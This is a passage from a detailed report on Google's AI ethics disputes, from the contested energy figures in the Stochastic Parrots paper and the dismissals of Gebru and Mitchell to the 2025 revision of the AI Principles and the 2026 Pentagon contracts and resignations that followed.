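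The published paper cites web pages accessed in January 2021, so it is not the draft Google reviewed and does not show what that draft left out. The published version does discuss filtering and auditing in relation to bias, and gives reasons to doubt that either can find every harm. Dean had a better case on energy, because the figure of 284 tonnes was wrong.

The figure came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They wanted to estimate the cost of a search in which Google's software had tried out many model designs and found one called the Evolved Transformer. They had not run the search themselves. Google's researchers had reported that it took 979 million training steps, and a large standard model needed 84 hours on eight graphics processors for every 300,000 steps. The calculation then went as follows:

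- 979 million steps ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours ≈ 274,120 hours
- 274,120 hours × 1.515 kilowatts × 1.58 (for cooling and other overheads) ≈ 656,000 kilowatt-hours
- 656,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide each, the US average ≈ 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes

The first line of the calculation is wrong because Google's software had tested its designs on a much smaller task and scaled up only the best ones, so a typical step took far less computation than was assumed. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) reported in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the real search used 200 of Google's own chips for 6.8 days. It consumed 7.5 megawatt-hours and caused 3.2 tonnes of emissions, 88 times less than the estimate.

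Google's efficiency explains only part of that gap. Patterson and colleagues calculated that the estimate would have been 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation. Google's better chips and data centres account for the remaining factor of nearly five. Cleaner electricity made almost no difference, because the electricity used for the search was about as carbon-intensive as the US average.

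They added that developers run such a search once and reuse the result. Using the Evolved Transformer for Meena, a Google chatbot, saved about 15 times the emissions of the search. Bender and colleagues were also wrong to write that Strubell's group "trained" a model with the search, and a careful reviewer would have asked them to change the passage.

But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" could not have cited this correction, which appeared in April 2021, about five months after the order to retract and a month after the conference published the paper. The correction's co-authors included Dean and the three Google researchers who had created the Evolved Transformer, so Google had the people who could have corrected the number during the review. Patterson and colleagues also acknowledged that the small test task was hard to spot in the original publication, and they thanked Strubell for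 suggestions.

Some of the "subsequent research" Dean mentioned existed in 2020. Google had already described GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that uses only a small share of them for each word. Patterson and colleagues put its training emissions at 4.3 tonnes. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), a later Google paper, calculated that by 2019 better models, chips and data centres could have cut the emissions from training a 2017-type Transformer by a factor of 65. These efficiency gains are a stronger objection than the wrong figure, since Bender and colleagues had assumed that environmental impact grows with a model's size.

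Patterson and colleagues also found evidence in the paper's favour. They estimated that training GPT-3, which uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every word, caused 552 tonnes of emissions. That is nearly twice the disputed 284 tonnes, and it was for a model that had actually been trained. They said Bender and Gebru's paper raised "several legitimate issues", and they too wanted researchers to publish their energy use.

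The energy section therefore needed revision, but it was one section of eight, and authors normally fix a missing citation by adding it. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Dean's objection is a reason to ask for changes, but it does not explain why Google demanded a retraction or withheld the written criticisms. Google told Simonite that managers were less open partly because they feared Gebru would spread their comments within the company. Some employees suspected a commercial motive, since Google already used BERT in its search engine, while others thought that rival responsible AI teams felt crowded. Simonite could not establish who made the decision or why.

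Google failed to stop the paper, which came out in March 2021 with four names on it and no Google affiliation. Gebru gave her affiliation as Black in AI, a group she had co-founded, and the fourth author was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk on the paper, Bender (2021) credited Mitchell by her real name and also named Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as contributors.

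### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell said publicly that she believed racism and sexism were behind Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources, she wrote a script to retrieve notes from her corporate email account in which she had recorded incidents of alleged discrimination. In January 2021 Google locked her account, saying its security software had detected her removing large amounts of data. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that the Alphabet Workers Union, of which she was a member, said it was "concerned" that the lockout was retaliation.

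Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. Its statement, published in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct, as well as of our security policies", including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Google said it had followed the recommendations of investigators and a review committee, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*.

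Mitchell wrote that firing Gebru had caused "a domino effect of trauma" for the team and that Google was increasingly punishing them for it, according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee who runs a script to copy company email may well break security rules, even if she does it to document discrimination, and a company may enforce those rules more strictly against a critic. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what she copied, where she sent it and how Google treated similar cases, none of which Google addressed in its public statement.

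### Protest, inquiry and departures

Within days, nearly 800 Google employees and more than 1,100 outside supporters signed a letter protesting Gebru's removal, VentureBeat reported. They wanted Google to disclose who had decided that the authors should withdraw the paper. Two weeks after her removal, her team asked Pichai for an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment. Nine Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Pichai. The fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

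Pichai promised an investigation. It ended on the day of Mitchell's dismissal, and Google declined to reveal its findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Dean announced in a memo that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, Google would more than double the number of people working on retention, and performance evaluations for vice-presidents and above would cover diversity, CNN reported. He wrote that Google should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry, but NDTV noted that he did not apologise to Gebru directly.

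Gebru replied that Google now planned to do some of the things she had presumably "got fired asking for", but without holding anyone accountable, according to The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher as company announces* (2021). Her description was fair on diversity, because her email had complained that managers gained nothing by hiring women, and Google was now giving its executives a reason to care.

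Gebru had wanted to know who reviewed papers and how. Dean instead promised researchers firmer guidance on "research goals and priorities", which a Google source said would mean more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics. Some researchers were already unhappy with such input. Nicholas Carlini had complained in an internal email that company lawyers had changed another paper on language models after Gebru's removal, playing down the problems it reported and deleting references to Google's technology. He compared the changes to "Big Brother stepping in".

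David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's treatment. Bengio, who had managed both women, left for Apple. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021 to do similar research outside the technology companies. She had told Simonite that researchers needed more choices than being paid "by the DOD [US Department of Defense] or by Google".

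### RAI-HCT

On 18 February 2021, the day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google announced that Croak would lead a new centre for responsible AI research and engineering, combining several teams, including what remained of Ethical AI. Croak had been a vice-president at Google for six years, and her work ranged from keeping its services running to providing public Wi-Fi at Indian railway stations, according to a Google post quoted by AFP. Grant and Bass (2021) reported that the new organization was meant to stabilize the groups working on ethics research and products after months of turmoil. Croak reported to Dean, who had defended the retraction order and still oversaw the researchers it had affected.

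The organization became known as Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, or RAI-HCT. Its staff studied problems such as unfair bias and made tools for product teams. In 2022, for example, Google released a ten-shade scale, developed with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, for checking whether image software works equally well across skin tones. Such work resembled Model Cards more than "Stochastic Parrots" because it helped engineers improve a product without addressing whether Google should build it.

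In April 2024, Pichai moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams joined the former Responsible Innovation staff in Trust and Safety. Researchers who work beside model builders have a better chance of changing a model before release, which Mitchell's team had often struggled to do. They may also find it harder to publish criticism of a model their own laboratory is about to launch.

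## The February 2025 revision and the military contracts that followed

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, announced a new version of the AI Principles on 4 February 2025. Pichai had moved Google's responsible AI researchers to Google DeepMind ten months earlier. The announcement appeared in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post largely about the company's annual safety report. *Responsible AI* listed three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It did not mention that Google had deleted the four exclusions.

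### The 2018 and 2025 texts compared

Google set out the new principles under three headings, with three or four points below each.

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Google proceeds where "we believe" benefits substantially exceed risks | Google develops and deploys AI where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" risks |
| Overall harm | An exclusion, subject to the benefit-risk test | No exclusion, but safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
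| Weapons | An exclusion | No mention |
| Surveillance | An exclusion where it violates internationally accepted norms | No mention, but a general commitment to privacy |
| International law and human rights | An exclusion for technology whose purpose contravenes them | "Appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to align with them |
| Custom or general-purpose work | One of four factors in the seventh objective | Only in the accompanying post |
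| Innovation | Scientific excellence is the sixth objective | "Bold innovation" is the first heading |
| National security and democracy | No mention, though Pichai listed permitted military work | Only in the accompanying post |

The exclusion on overall harm had mostly repeated the benefit-risk test, so deleting it changed little. The other three exclusions had ruled out projects regardless of their benefits, and nothing in the new principles does that. Google could now build a missile's guidance system if it concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks and that the work respected international law.

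Google also dropped the words "we believe" from the test. Read literally, the new wording is stricter, because an outsider could show that Google broke the test by proving that the risks outweighed the benefits. But Google still does the weighing and still sets no threshold for "substantially".

The 2025 revision made the wording on international law broader but weaker. The 2018 exclusion concerned only a technology's purpose, whereas the new commitment to oversight and due diligence applies throughout development and deployment, and so could cover a customer's misuse of a lawful product. But Google no longer promises to refuse anything on these grounds. It promises "appropriate" mechanisms that serve human rights, social responsibility and "user goals" together, and does not say which takes priority when a user's goal conflicts with the other two.

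Several 2018 objectives remain in shorter form, including those on unfair bias, privacy and safety testing. Google had also promised people "relevant explanations, and appeal", but the revision keeps only "feedback mechanisms". The distinction between custom and general-purpose work moved to the post, where Manyika and Hassabis wrote that Google would "take into account" whether a project needed bespoke research, without saying that this would count against it.

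### The reasons for the revision and the objections to it

Manyika and Hassabis gave three reasons for the revision. The first was that AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones. The second was that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had meanwhile published common frameworks that companies could follow. The third was that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

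A list of forbidden applications fits a general-purpose model less neatly than it fits a single product, but the 2018 text partly allowed for this by asking about a technology's "principal purpose" and how closely Google was involved. The common frameworks are a weaker reason. Google now bases its annual report on one from NIST, the US standards institute, which is a voluntary method for managing risk and does not forbid weapons or any other use. Competition between states explains why Google might want to do military work, but not why it also deleted the surveillance exclusion, which had only ever covered surveillance that violated international norms.

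Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, objected in a letter to Pichai on 19 February (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They pointed out that the announcement had not mentioned the deletions and that the new language gave no guidance on which technologies Google would refuse to build. They asked whether Google was already developing anything that could be considered a weapon, and whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before starting work that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

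Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, said in April 2025 that he was "very disappointed". He guessed that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but said he had no inside information. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes the interview. Alex Turner was a research scientist at the laboratory and became the most detailed critic of its military policy.

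### DeepMind's pledges and "nothing's changed"

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, four years before Google published its AI Principles, the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes", according to Hassabis, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. This condition was far stricter than the 2018 principles, which allowed military work on search and rescue, cybersecurity and much else.

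In 2018 DeepMind, its co-founders Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. They promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The pledge was much narrower than the sale condition because it did not cover weapons whose every strike a person approves.

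After the 2025 revision, an interviewer reminded Hassabis of the sale condition and asked whether he had compromised, now that militaries including those of the United States and Israel were buying DeepMind's technology. Hassabis said he did not think so. He said the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said. He added that the fundamental thing had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

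Turner replies that Hassabis cannot have both removed the prohibitions and left the principles unchanged. He argues that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. If the rule is to decide each case as it comes up, he adds, nobody can violate it.

Hassabis is right that the benefit-risk test was in the 2018 text. But Google also refused some work then without applying the test, and it has since dropped those refusals. Hassabis himself began his answer by saying that Google had "updated things recently" because of geopolitical uncertainty. Turner makes the stronger argument, although he overstates his second point. Google could violate the test, for instance by launching a product it had itself judged too risky, but outsiders would seldom find out.

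Hassabis argued against fixed prohibitions when he explained to his biographer why he gave up trying to win DeepMind a semi-independent legal structure. He said it is "not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance" because people will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". He chose instead to earn trust inside Google, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

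Project Maven gives this argument some support, because the weapons exclusion never settled whether Maven was allowed. But an unclear exclusion can be rewritten, and Google had already noted below the 2018 list that it "may evolve". On governance, Turner answers that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but with less transparency and with shares and friendships in the company to lose.

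### Military work from July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". Such work is closer to custom development than to selling a finished product. All four contracts also provided for a two-way exchange of information.

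Google's Gemini also powers GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that the platform reached 1.5 million daily users six months after its launch in December 2025.

Google did withdraw from one project, a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Its proposal was among those that advanced, but on 11 February 2026 Google told the government that it was leaving. According to the Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing".

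If the review decided the matter, Google could still refuse weapons work even without a written exclusion. But because Google gave a different reason, outsiders did not learn what work it would now refuse. Turner accepts that the review has "teeth", at least sometimes. He worries about contracts that do not specify the uses, because reviewers cannot weigh the benefits and risks of a use they never hear about.

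### The classified agreement of April 2026

Google signed such a contract two months later. By Turner's account, the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until July to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Throughout March, senior managers at Google assured Turner that the company would not accept such terms.

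Google signed the classified-work deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its Pentagon contract and would provide access to its AI through an API. The terms are less certain because they come from a report in The Information, whose account of the central phrase rested on one anonymous source, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* pointed out. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified-network documents.

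Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides state that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". The terms give Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and they require Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

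Lawyers focused on the words "should not", which express a wish, whereas "shall not" would create a duty. Experts told Fortune that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to respect these limits. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, read the terms as letting the government do anything lawful and requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that gets in the way. He thought that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

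The limits would be modest even if they were binding. They do not cover surveillance of people abroad, and they permit autonomous weapons, including target selection, under whatever oversight counts as "appropriate". The law does not limit surveillance much either. Legal experts told Fortune that US agencies may lawfully buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI.

The 2018 principles might not have prevented the agreement. Google could have argued, as it could with Project Nimbus, that the principal purpose of a general-purpose model is not to injure anyone. That argument would have been harder to make for a contract under which the model could be used to select targets and Google must adjust its filters for the customer. Pichai's assurance that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons" would have been even harder to repeat. After the revision, Google did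 not have to defend the agreement on either ground.

Google defended the agreement mainly as ordinary business. Management told staff that providing API access to its commercial models, "with industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security. In a memo, Google told them that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so. It could also argue that its competitors had accepted similar terms. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Anthropic was not on the list, and the way it was treated makes it plausible that Google saw a serious business risk in refusing.

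With an ordinary API, requests pass through the supplier's servers, where the supplier can check them. Turner guesses that Gemini instead runs on machines inside the Pentagon's isolated network, since classified requests could hardly be sent to Google. If so, API access does not let Google see how the military uses the model.

Whether the agreement breaks the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons depends on what counts as support. There is no public evidence that Gemini has controlled such a weapon, and a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. Turner argues that a company supports autonomous weapons if it supplies its best AI to a military that wants them and gives up any say over how that AI is used: "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He thinks signatories who stay should either explain how this is consistent with the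 pledge or say they no longer hold to it.

### The staff response

Turner had offered Google an alternative. His 25-page proposal would have required human control over each use of force and barred the use of AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member body appointed by the chief scientist would have reviewed defence contracts. Executives could have overruled the body, but Google would have had to disclose any overruling in a yearly report to its AI staff. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but he never received their assessment. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms, in which case Google would have had to walk away.

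In an open letter reported on the day of the signing, other employees urged Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". More than 600 people signed the letter, and a week later one DeepMind researcher put the total at around a thousand. Google never announced the agreement internally, according to Turner, who heard about it late at night in a group chat.

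Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android's platform security, also resigned over the agreement, and Collins (2026) took the headline *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* from his complaint. Jeff Dean, who Turner had hoped would threaten to resign, left that summer to found a company. Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which raised fears for the team's independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. No public evidence connects Dean's departure or the team's move to the Pentagon agreement.

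Two more DeepMind employees resigned in October and explained their reasons to the BBC. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, said Google's oversight was too weak for classified work, because the company seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI and little visibility into that use. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, objected to Google's work with both the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had been working on more efficient power grids, stopped work the day after news of the agreement, and used sick leave and holiday until she resigned.

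Google told the BBC that it followed "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which included compliance with its acceptable use policies and the AI Principles. It added that staff had safe channels for raising concerns and were protected from retaliation. Google's response did not answer Kirsch's question about what the company can see and stop after it enters a contract.

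Nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations led Google to give up Maven in 2018. The 2026 letter drew about a quarter as many signatures, and Google kept the agreement. Laura Nolan, who had left Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google's restrictions on internal communication had made organising harder. Some staff did not know about the letter. Google's position had also changed, since in 2018 it risked losing a customer, while by the time of the 2026 letter it had just seen the government try to punish a competitor.

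The earlier protest still had some effect. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might "bow out again". Their concern grew when Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but this did not prevent the deal.

They did win a concession on speech. Employees' contracts barred them from criticising Google for life, and DeepMind researchers protested that this could silence warnings about AI's risks. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in early November Google said it would ease the terms for new recruits. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), an executive also told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise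 the company after leaving.
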